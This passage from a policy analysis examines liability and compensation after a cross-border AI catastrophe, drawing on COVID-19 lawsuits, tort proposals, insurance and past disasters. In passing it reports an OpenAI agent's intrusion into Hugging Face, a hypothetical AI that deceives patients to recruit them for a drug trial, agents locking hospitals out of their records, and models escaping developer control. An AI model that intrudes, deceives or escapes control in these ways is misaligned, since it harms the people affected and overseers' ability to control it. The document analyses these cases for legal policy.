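Wuhan's government, the Academy and the Institute had meanwhile sued Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court on 30 April 2025, alleging that the state and its attorneys general had invented claims about a cover-up and hoarding. The court formally accepted the case in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026), and the plaintiffs want an apology and 356.44 billion yuan, about $53 billion.

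The Wuhan suit also faces an immunity problem. China's immunity law, in effect since 2024, allows some claims for injury and property damage, but only if the foreign state acted inside China, and Missouri's officials made their accusations in America. The court could instead rely on a reciprocity rule, under which China may give a foreign state less immunity if that state's courts have given China less. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit* doubts that immunity will stop a case with such high political stakes.

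Missouri probably owns nothing in China that a court could seize, so the countersuit matters mainly as a threat. If Missouri persuaded an American court to hand over Chinese government bonds, China could respond by seizing American property, not just Missouri's, because the United States is internationally responsible for what Missouri does. An American state that sued over an AI catastrophe could similarly start a conflict that the federal government had not chosen.

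The two lawsuits also rest on incompatible accounts of China's conduct. Judge Limbaugh accepted that China had deliberately suppressed information about the disease. The Wuhan plaintiffs maintain that China reported the outbreak promptly and sent medical teams abroad. Missouri will probably not appear in Wuhan, so the Chinese court is likely to hear the plaintiffs' account unchallenged, as the American court did.

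### How withheld evidence blocked an answer

Most of the evidence that could settle the question was in China, which the answer might embarrass. China stood to gain little by releasing it. Records showing an accident would have exposed the country to enormous claims, while critics might have dismissed clean records as altered.

For the same reason, China's refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two hypotheses equally likely. The observer expects a government to withhold laboratory records 90% of the time if its laboratory was to blame and 70% of the time if it was not, since innocent governments also dislike foreign inspectors. After a refusal, the chance of a laboratory accident is

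0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

If governments had agreed beforehand to open such records, an innocent one might refuse only 20% of the time. The same refusal would then raise the chance to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%.

An advance agreement between Washington and Beijing to preserve and share AI logs after a disaster would therefore help even if the guilty party broke it.

Accusations probably made cooperation worse, although it is hard to say how much. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry, and the next month China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, officially for unrelated reasons. China allowed a joint mission with WHO in early 2021 but in July rejected a plan for further work that included audits of Wuhan's laboratories. By then President Biden had publicly ordered an intelligence review of the origin. But China's secrecy began before foreign governments had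 accused anyone. On 3 January 2020 its health commission ordered laboratories not to publish findings about the new disease without permission.

Neither government has suffered much politically at home for its account. In a 2023 YouGov poll, about two-thirds of Americans thought the virus had probably or definitely come from a Chinese laboratory, a far more confident view than that of most US intelligence agencies. Chinese officials can promote their account through state media and censor others. Admitting doubt would mainly please foreigners, which makes a later compromise difficult.

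### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Unlike a virus, an AI system cannot arise without someone building it, so investigators of an AI catastrophe would not have to consider a natural origin. They might still have to determine whether the cause was an accident, a theft or a government order.

After an AI catastrophe, a cloud host, a customer and the victims may each have records of what an agent did, some of which could be outside the suspected country, whereas animals in a closed market disappear within days. The developer may also be a private company whose interests differ from its government's, as OpenAI's admission over Hugging Face showed, but China's laboratory, regulator and diplomats all answered to the same state. The comparison with COVID-19 is therefore closest for a system that an army or intelligence agency runs on its own computers.

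WHO's members had given it a mandate to study the virus's origin, so it could ask China for specific records and state publicly that it had not received them. No international body has a comparable mandate to request an AI developer's logs.

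## Liability rules enacted and proposed for frontier AI developers

Even if victims had all of a developer's logs, they would need a rule that made the developer pay. As of early December 2026, the United States, the European Union, Britain and China have no statute on who must pay for a catastrophe caused by frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Victims would have to rely on tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence and product liability. Proposals to change this differ mainly on whether victims should have to prove fault and who should pay once the developer's money runs out.

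### Tort law in the United States

State judges made most American tort law, which applies to new technologies without new statutes. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, expects it to be the main law governing frontier AI until governments adopt preventive regulation. Courts have only begun to hear important cases. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

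Product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute products. Ramakrishnan says it may not cover some models, including those that a developer uses only internally or whose weights it gives away. OpenAI never sold the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, for example, so product liability may not apply to it. Negligence claims don't require a sale or distribution, but American courts seldom award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and the claimant has to show what the developer did wrong. Claimants in California still have to show this, even though the state bars developers from blaming the AI's autonomy.

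Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule and have courts extend it in two ways. The first borrows from product law, where a jury may infer a defect if a new car's steering fails. If an AI agent behaved much as a criminal would, for example by locking a hospital out of its records, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what went wrong in training. The second would let victims recover for financial or emotional injury when the model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Together, these changes would help many victims of the hypothetical catastrophe, whose losses are mostly financial.

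### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration has preferred existing liability law to new safety rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks both argue that liability law would work better. Lawyers told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for this role, and that few precedents settle how developers and users should share responsibility. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports liability but objects to treating it as a reason not to regulate (*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, 2026).

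Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). How much this would add to California's computer crime law depends on whether a claimant must still prove that the company knew about the intrusion. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have drafted a duty of care for AI companies, along with a power to block releases (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Victims could recover money under the duty of care only if they could sue for a breach of it.

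The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk and would override state laws aimed at frontier models. It grew out of a June draft that would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

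Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

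Neither Stanciuc nor Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports any rule on damages in Anthropic's draft bill, so victims could presumably still sue. The draft would affect their lawsuits indirectly, through its effect on state law. State reporting laws create records that claimants can use, and breaking a safety law can be evidence of negligence. Hashim adds that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, which could defeat a request like Florida's for an order halting OpenAI's development work. Anthropic has since conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

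Supporters of overriding state law argue that fifty sets of liability rules would burden small developers, and that courts cannot judge reasonable care while the industry's norms are still forming. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes about tort law as a tool for AI safety, replied in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that Congress would be removing existing rules without replacing them. His objection was to a proposed ten-year moratorium, and it has less force against a bill like FRONTIER, which would replace state duties with federal ones. None of these bills has become law. Democrats are preparing more, including on company liability, for when they take control of Congress in January, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes in *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

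### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers only access it over the internet. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its representative in the EU.

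The directive also eases the burden of proof. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. National law cannot cap compensation.

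Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. If Firm A's agent shut down a hospital in Lyon, the family of a patient who died because a ventilator failed could claim. The hospital could not recover the cost of rebuilding its systems, and a shop whose card payments stopped would get nothing. The directive also does not cover a model that its developer never put on the market.

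A second EU law would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Once a claimant had shown that a company breached a duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Tran reads the two texts as a sign that European lawmakers recognise how hard it is for AI victims to prove their case. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, which leaves companies that suffer losses with ordinary national law.

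The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a draft legal statement on AI harms under the law of England and Wales in January 2026. According to the draft, an AI system cannot itself be liable, but courts can apply ordinary negligence law to the people and companies behind it. The statement does not bind courts, though English judges have relied on the taskforce's earlier statement about cryptocurrency. British product liability still follows the EU's older rules, under which it is doubtful whether software supplied on its own is a product. English negligence law, like American law, rarely compensates purely financial loss.

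China has no general statute on AI liability either. Its Civil Code makes producers strictly liable for defective products and other defendants liable mainly for fault. In a case that became public in January 2026, a Hangzhou court applied the fault rule to the company behind a chatbot that had given a user false information about a college and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the chatbot was a service, not a product, that its promise did not bind the company, and that the company had taken reasonable care. Chinese courts do not follow precedent as strictly as American ones, but if other courts take the same view, people harmed by a Chinese model will have to prove that its developer was at fault, while the developer holds the evidence.

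### Strict liability above a threshold

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a model law in July 2026 for American states to adopt. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- the death of at least 100 people
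- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

The Act would cover a developer that has directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold legislators could change, and that controls a model capable of such harm. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, each would be liable to victims for the full damages and could recover part of them from the others. A developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Deployers, cloud hosts and users would not be liable under the Act, though other laws would still apply to them. The Act would also void contract terms that make customers cover the developer's liability.

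The argument for this rule comes from the law on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Someone who blasts in a town pays for broken windows however careful the work was, because care cannot remove the danger and the blaster chose to impose it. Courts could extend this doctrine to AI without legislation, but they consider whether the risk stays high despite reasonable care, and judges may hesitate to find that it does when the science is disputed. The ARCH Act would settle the question by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories.

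The deaths and injuries counted toward the threshold can come from separate incidents over twelve months, across all of a developer's models. If a company's chatbots caused two deaths a week through bad medical advice, they would cause 104 in a year, and the company would be strictly liable for a "catastrophe" even though nobody had noticed the deaths as one event. If the total were 99, every family would have to prove negligence or a defect.

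Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers pay for the harm their models cause but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion and give users another $50 billion of value they do not pay for, but would still cause $20 billion of expected harm after careful testing. Releasing it would leave society $40 billion better off. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $10 billion and would not release it, while under negligence a careful developer could release it because it would not be liable for the remaining harm.

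This objection is strong for ordinary harms but weak for catastrophes. Liability gives a developer that can pay at most $40 billion no more reason to avoid a $300 billion disaster than a $40 billion one, so the developer already gives the largest risks too little weight. Negligence is also flawed because courts applying it mostly consider whether the company took the available precautions, and rarely whether it should have built the system at all.

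Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could harm the people it protects if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. This is more plausible for customers, who would pay for the developer's liability through higher prices, than for strangers such as Hugging Face's users. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that no single rule suits every kind of AI harm. Their view is compatible with a strict rule that applies only to catastrophes.

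The ARCH Act would not require developers to hold insurance or pay into a fund. It would make Firm A's liability much easier to establish in the invented case, but Firm A would still have only about $40 billion.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil called some harms "practically non-compensable", including human extinction, disasters that would stop the courts from working, and losses that no company or insurer could pay. At $13 million per death, roughly the figure American regulators use, a million deaths would come to $13 trillion.

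Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks before they materialise, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some fall ill. The patients' injuries are easy to compensate, but a system willing to deceive people for a drug company might have done something far worse in another setting. Weil would make the company pay punitive damages for having run that risk.

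A simple version of the calculation shows how large the award would need to be. Suppose the system had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose it also had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident like the one in the trial. Since the court can charge the company only if the minor accident happens, the award has to be

$100 million / 0.1 = $1 billion

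for the company to face the full expected cost beforehand. A large developer could pay $1 billion, though not $10 trillion.

American law would make this difficult. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. If the patients' injuries came to $20 million, that would allow about $180 million. Weil has some support in a 1993 case, in which the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did.

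Estimating the probability of a catastrophe is a harder problem than the law. Raising the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies the award by ten, and juries would have little to guide them. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives estimates by prominent AI scientists and executives of the overall chance of catastrophe, ranging from about 10% to more than 50%. The chance that one particular system would have caused a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. A company might also avoid minor accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by training the system never to lie to trial patients while leaving it ready to deceive everyone else. The scheme also can't work for a danger that gives no warning, because there would be no earlier accident to sue over.

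The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises Weil's programme of punitive damages, strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Weil made the case again after the Hugging Face intrusion, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). The insurance requirement would do most for victims of an actual catastrophe, since punitive damages go to people hurt in minor accidents.

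### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and that this is especially worrying because society depends on the same companies to find them.

Take a developer whose model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. If the company has never tested for the flaw, claimants have a 30% chance of proving negligence, and the company expects to pay

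0.02 × 0.3 × $1 billion = $6 million.

Now suppose it runs a test, finds the flaw and manages to halve the risk. The test report is on file, so after an accident claimants have an 80% chance of proving that the company released a model it knew was dangerous. The company now expects to pay

0.01 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $8 million.

The developer has made the model safer but weakened its own legal position. Claimants could likewise use OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion against the company.

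Strict liability would arguably remove much of the disincentive to test. If a developer must pay whether or not it was careless, halving the risk cuts its expected liability from $20 million to $10 million, and the saving covers the cost of the test. Ramakrishnan does not think any change to liability rules can fully solve the problem. Under Weil's proposal, for example, a developer's internal estimate that its model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would give a court the evidence it needs to award $1 billion in punitive damages.

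A law could shield test results from use in court, but that would take away victims' best evidence. It could also treat the failure to test as negligence, which would raise the 30% in the example for the developer that didn't test. But a court would then have to know which tests a careful company would have run for a danger that nobody had yet described. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or independent experts must check developers' risk work in advance. This seems right, because a company that must run a test and share the result gains nothing by avoiding the knowledge. The Trump administration's approach adds to the incentive to avoid it. Its AI task force demanded in October that companies disclose incidents immediately, while officials rely on lawsuits, in which each disclosure is evidence.

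### Making rival developers share the loss

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that when a frontier developer cannot pay all the damages from a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. American states already have a similar system for insurers, in which a guaranty association collects money from the other insurers to pay a failed insurer's policyholders.

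Each competitor's share of the damages a developer can't pay would depend on how risky that competitor is, which a regulator could approximate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Suppose a developer causes $60 billion of damage and can pay only $40 billion. If three competitors have risk scores of 5, 3 and 2, they would pay $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion of the remaining $20 billion.

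Friedman's scheme could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. His simplest safeguard is that competitors pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own means. He notes that the hazard already exists, since victims bear any losses a company cannot pay. Under his scheme, those losses would fall on competitors, who can monitor one another and have a reason to object to risky behavior.

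He is less sure about bankrupting the responsible developer, because it might be close to an important safety advance, or its staff and models might pass to a less careful owner. It could instead pay a fixed sum, a percentage of its capacity, or an amount decided by a public authority. Competitors' payments could then be loans that the responsible company must repay.

The scheme has two limits that seem more serious than moral hazard. Friedman accepts that it does nothing if courts rarely find the first company liable, so it would have to be combined with something like the ARCH Act or Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. It also has no obvious limit on what each company could owe. American reactor owners know the most they can owe for another plant's accident. A $260 billion shortfall, by contrast, could bankrupt several AI developers in turn, just when investors were abandoning the whole industry.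 A cap on each company's contribution would prevent that but leave victims with more of the loss.

### What insurers cover

Liability insurance is supposed to cover damages that a company cannot pay itself, but insurers have been withdrawing from AI. More than 60 property and casualty insurers asked regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), a study for a Washington think tank. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests.

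Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, an industry body. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes one such form, CG 40 47, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. W.R. Berkley proposed broader wording that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a victim who blamed an AI system in court papers might remove the cover that would have paid the claim. Other insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a small part of the policy's limit.

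A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them. Coverage in this market is limited to about $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI can reportedly buy no more than about $300 million of coverage, or 0.1% of the loss in the hypothetical case.

Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. One flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, whereas insurance depends on most customers having no claim in any given year. Insurers also cannot see how a customer uses AI, and past losses give no stable average. Allen's examples range from C$812 for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These are problems for Weil's proposal of compulsory insurance. If the law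 required $20 billion of cover and nobody sold it, the requirement would effectively ban development unless the state supplied the cover.

### State backing

Allen proposes that the federal government back private insurers, as it does for terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act's programme starts only when the industry's losses pass $200 million. An insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its annual premiums in the relevant lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to a total of $100 billion a year for the programme, and can later recover some of what it paid through a charge on policies.

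The backstop pays insurers, so it would cover only insured losses. Congress addressed this problem in 2002 by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover, and an AI version would need the same rule to overcome the new exclusions. A $100 billion limit would cover at most a third of a $300 billion loss. An alternative closer to the nuclear power model would add a layer of industry or public money above each developer's own insurance.

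Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite the risks of a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. One answer is that taxpayers will bear much of the cost anyway, as Japan's did after Fukushima, and that a government that promises cover in advance can charge for it and insist on inspections. That answer fails if the charge is too low, because the scheme then subsidises risk-taking. Allen also wants a certification scheme modelled on the SAFETY Act, which limits the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism technology. An AI version with the same protection could leave victims worse off than they are under ordinary negligence law. According to Allen, China already uses state insurance policy to speed up the adoption of AI, which makes it politically harder for the United States to refuse to share the risk.

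### An international fund

Tran examines schemes for vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear accidents and environmental damage to find a way to compensate people across borders. Strict liability, channelling of liability and a pooled fund recur in the designs that might suit AI. Tran does not propose a particular institution, so who would pay, and above which threshold, remains open.

The COVID-19 vaccine scheme for 92 poorer countries is a possible model for a fund. It paid lump sums to people whom the vaccines had seriously injured, without requiring proof of fault, and a small charge on each dose financed it. An AI fund could charge developers for computing power or sales, but the charge alone would raise money slowly. If developers together earned $200 billion a year and paid 1% of it, the fund would collect $2 billion a year and need 130 years to cover the $260 billion that Firm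 A cannot pay. It would have to borrow after a catastrophe and recover the money from the industry over decades.

Besides the variety of harms that AI can cause, Tran sees a political obstacle, because the states whose companies would pay the most are competing to lead in AI. Tran thinks states are most likely to cooperate in a crisis that threatens everyone at once, since governments have coordinated quickly in financial emergencies when the harm from acting separately was plain. States might therefore create a fund after a first catastrophe, which would be too late for its victims unless the fund paid retrospectively.

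### Which rules would reach victims abroad

Most of these rules were written for people at home.

| Rule or proposal | Use to a victim in another country |
|---|---|
| American negligence and product law | Available if an American court keeps the case, though it may apply the law of the victim's country |
| Revised EU directive | Mainly for people harmed in the EU; a European court would often apply the victim's own law to others |
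| ARCH Act | Available on its wording, if the model was on offer in a state that adopted it |
| Punitive damages for near misses | May prevent harm abroad, but compensates only the victims of the smaller accident |
| Shared liability among developers | Available after a judgment against the first developer, if the statute does not exclude foreigners |
| Insurance backstop like the one for terrorism | Little, since the terrorism programme mostly covers losses in the United States |
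| International fund | Available by design, if the victim's country has joined |

The ARCH Act is the most generous of the American proposals to victims. It applies if the victim lives in the enacting state, if the harm occurs there, or if the developer made the model available there. If California adopted it, a patient in Nairobi could use it to sue any developer that had made its model available in California. An American court might still send the case to Kenya, and the developer would argue that a state legislature cannot regulate accidents abroad.

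Another difficulty is that the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a federal statute concerned with systems vital to the United States. An agent that disabled hospitals only in Kenya would therefore have to kill 100 people, injure 500 or damage more than $1 billion of property before the Act applied, and wiped records may not count as property. If the agent also disabled hospitals in Ohio, the infrastructure test would be met, and the Kenyan victims would have a much better argument that their losses were part of the same catastrophe.

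## How the cost of an AI catastrophe would probably be divided

Most of those proposals are not law, so the best guide to who would pay for an AI catastrophe is who paid after earlier disasters. The table covers payments to victims, but for Chernobyl it includes only payments to victims outside the Soviet Union.

| Case | Time to find the cause | Blamed | Paid | Share of the loss paid | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
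| Trail Smelter | Source obvious; 12–15 years to settle the damage | The company | Canada, which could bill the company | All the damage the tribunal accepted | Treaty |
| Cosmos 954 | Same day | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | 21% of the clean-up cost | Settlement, with a treaty in force |
| Bhopal | Leak obvious; no court ruled on how it began | Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary | Union Carbide | 14% of India's claim | Settlement |
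| Chernobyl | Under 3 days for the source, 6 years for the design flaw | Soviet Union | Victims' own governments | Nothing from the Soviet Union | None |
| Deepwater Horizon, American claims | Source obvious; 4 years to divide the fault | BP, Transocean, Halliburton | Mostly BP | No agreed total; BP's bill was $61.6 billion | Statute, settlements and rulings |
| Deepwater Horizon, Mexican claims | As above | BP | BP | $25.5 million of a disputed loss | Settlement |
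| Fukushima | At once | TEPCO | TEPCO, with state money | No agreed total; ¥9.7 trillion by 2021 | Statute |
| NotPetya | Days for analysts, almost 8 months for governments | Russia | Some victims' insurers | Nothing from Russia | Insurance contracts |
| COVID-19 | Still unknown | China and the United States, by each other | Nobody | Nothing | Default judgments, uncollected |
| Hugging Face | 10 days | OpenAI | Nobody, as far as is known | No reported payment | Lawsuits pending |

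### What the cases have in common

Victims can go unpaid even when the cause is found quickly. Foreign governments traced the Chernobyl fallout to its source within three days, but the Soviet Union paid their farmers nothing. Victims are worse off when the cause is not found, because they have nobody to sue. Some arrangements avoid this problem because they do not depend on blame. The oil tanker fund agreed to pay for tar from an unidentified ship, and Merck's insurers settled although no court had decided who released NotPetya.

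Canada and the Soviet Union are the only governments in the table that compensated another country, and both had accepted responsibility by treaty beforehand. Japan and Germany also spent public money on victims, but on their own residents. In other cases, governments have sometimes paid foreigners without such a treaty, usually in amounts too small to be a precedent for an AI catastrophe.

Companies paid most when a government that wanted them to pay also had power over their property. BP's payments in the United States are an example. Mexico's claims against BP are the exception, since BP had the same assets in the United States but American law gave the Mexican states no right to them.

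The percentages in the table are low except for Trail, which was a small dispute between neighbours in which the tribunal refused to count several kinds of loss. The ten well-known disasters in the table are not a fair sample, and a share of a claim is not the same as a share of a cost. Still, little in the table suggests that victims in thirty countries would recover most of $300 billion.

### The first ten days

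In the hypothetical case, Firm A of State X builds an agent system and Firm B of State Y deploys it. The agent system disables hospital and payment systems in thirty countries, and for ten days nobody knows whose it is. That delay is realistic, since the intrusion at Hugging Face also took ten days to trace.

During those ten days, victims have nobody to sue and no assets they can ask a court to freeze. Hospitals pay for repairs out of their reserves, and governments lend money to them and to the banks. No law obliges anyone else to help at this stage, so this step is as certain as any other.

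How governments would behave is a matter of judgment, but at least one would probably accuse a rival. The accusation would give insurers a reason to withhold payment under some cyber policies, and it would be awkward for the government to withdraw.

Delay can also destroy evidence. If Firm B deletes its logs after seven days, by the tenth day it will have lost the logs from the first three days, including any that show what triggered the agent.

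### The claims against Firm A and Firm B

Once investigators trace the system, victims sue both firms, some at home and some in State X or State Y. Under settled law in most countries, a company must pay for physical damage it carelessly causes, and two companies can share the fault. We can only guess how a judge would divide it. If the flaw lay in the model, and Firm B had given the agent more access than it needed, a reasonable split would be 70% for Firm A and 30% for Firm B, close to the split between BP and its contractors. If Firm B had ignored written limits on the agent's use, its share could exceed half.

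The division would matter much less to the victims than to the firms' lawyers. Firm A has $40 billion and $1 billion of insurance:

$41 billion / $300 billion ≈ 14%.

Firm A therefore runs out of money if it bears more than 14% of the fault. The figures below exclude Firm B's money, since its $2 billion would raise the victims' recovery by less than one percentage point.

Firm A would almost certainly seek bankruptcy protection. Under most countries' insolvency laws, lenders with a claim on particular assets collect first, and ordinary creditors share the remainder in proportion to what they are owed. If $40 billion remains for the victims, a hospital that lost $10 million would get about $1.3 million.

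Even that is optimistic. BP kept selling oil while it paid for the spill, but an AI developer whose product had shut down hospitals in thirty countries might lose its customers within a month, or State X might order it to switch off its models. Much of the $40 billion could disappear before the victims collected it.

Many courts would also reject claims from businesses that lost sales only because payment systems were down. If those businesses had lost $200 billion, they would recover nothing, and the other $100 billion of claims would share the $41 billion and recover 41%. The uncompensated total would still be $259 billion, but those businesses would bear more of it.

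### Who bears the other $259 billion

Judging by the earlier cases, money would arrive in roughly this order:

1. **Within days**, victims use their own savings and emergency help from their governments.
2. **Within months**, victims' own insurers begin to pay. Disputed claims take far longer, and Merck waited six and a half years for the last of its insurers.
3. **Perhaps within months**, Firm A sets up a fund under pressure from State X, as BP did under pressure from the White House. State X would press hardest for its own residents.
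4. **After several years**, Firm A's remaining assets reach the victims through the bankruptcy court.
5. **Last, if at all**, State X pays other governments.

Under settled law, an insurer that pays a victim usually takes over the victim's right to sue, so insurers would compete with uninsured victims for Firm A's money.

Insurers would probably pay only a small share. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that cyber policies would cover only 10–20% of the losses of the largest American companies. Hospitals and shops in poorer countries buy less insurance, and Tran warns that relying on private insurance can entrench unequal access to compensation where insurance markets are weak. Across thirty countries, a fair guess is 10%, or $30 billion. Suppose also that the victims' governments spend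 $60 billion on rescues that nobody repays.

The table shows how the loss would be divided under those assumptions, in billions of dollars. The insurers' amounts are their losses after any recovery from Firm A.

| Who bears the loss | No new rules | Industry-wide fund of $50 billion | State X pays voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A and its insurer | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Other AI developers | 0 | 50 | 0 |
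| State X | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Victims' own insurers | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Victims' own governments | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Victims | 169 | 119 | 115 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 300 |

A $50 billion fund would be more than three times the size of the American reactor owners' pool. It would raise the share paid by the AI industry from 14% to 30%. The fund would have to be almost 17 times the size of the pool to cover the whole gap. The table is for a fund that pays only uninsured losses. If insurers could claim too, they would get some of the $50 billion.

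The last column assumes that State X covers 21% of the shortfall, the proportion of its clean-up costs that Canada recovered from the Soviet Union:

0.21 × $259 billion ≈ $54 billion.

State X could probably afford more. If its economy were as large as that of the United States, the full $259 billion would be less than 1% of its annual output. But State X would have no legal duty to pay unless it had failed to exercise due diligence, and its taxpayers would question why they should cover a private company's losses abroad. So $54 billion is closer to the best plausible outcome than to the likely one.

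State X would find it harder to refuse to pay if it had helped create the risk. Tran finds that few scholars want states to fully underwrite AI compensation, except where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. A government that had paid for part of Firm A's research, or used the same agent in its own ministries, would fit that exception.

Even if the fund and State X both paid, the victims, their insurers and their governments would still bear $155 billion, slightly more than half of the loss.

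### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the next table changes one fact of the case and keeps the rest the same. The percentages are rough and assume no new rules, except in rows that include a fund.

| Changed fact | Settled law | Matter of judgment | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves stole the model's weights and ran the agent | The thieves owe the full loss | Whether Firm A guarded the weights carelessly | About 4% |
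| Firm A had released the weights to everyone | Firm B answers for its own carelessness | Whether Firm A owes strangers anything | Almost nothing to 14% |
| Nobody ever establishes the origin | Victims generally need a defendant | Whether a court would spread the loss among developers | Nothing, or 17% with a $50 billion fund |
| A state laboratory built the model | A state answers for its own organs | Whether it broke an obligation, and whether it would pay | Nothing to 21% |
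| State Y's armed forces were using the agent | A state answers for its armed forces | Whether it would admit the facts and pay | Probably nothing |

**Stolen weights.** The thieves are unlikely to be found or to have $300 billion, so victims would turn to Firm A and argue that its security was poor. Courts often treat a criminal's deliberate act as breaking the link between a company's carelessness and the harm. They are less willing to do so when the crime is exactly what the company should have guarded against, and a developer that had warned publicly about the theft of its weights could hardly call theft unforeseeable. The difficult question would be how much security is reasonable against a foreign intelligence service. If the victims had a 30% chance of winning, their claim would be worth

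0.3 × $41 billion ≈ $12 billion,

or 4% of the loss, and the parties might settle near that figure. If the thieves worked for a government, NotPetya suggests that it would pay nothing, and insurers could invoke their exclusions for state-backed attacks.

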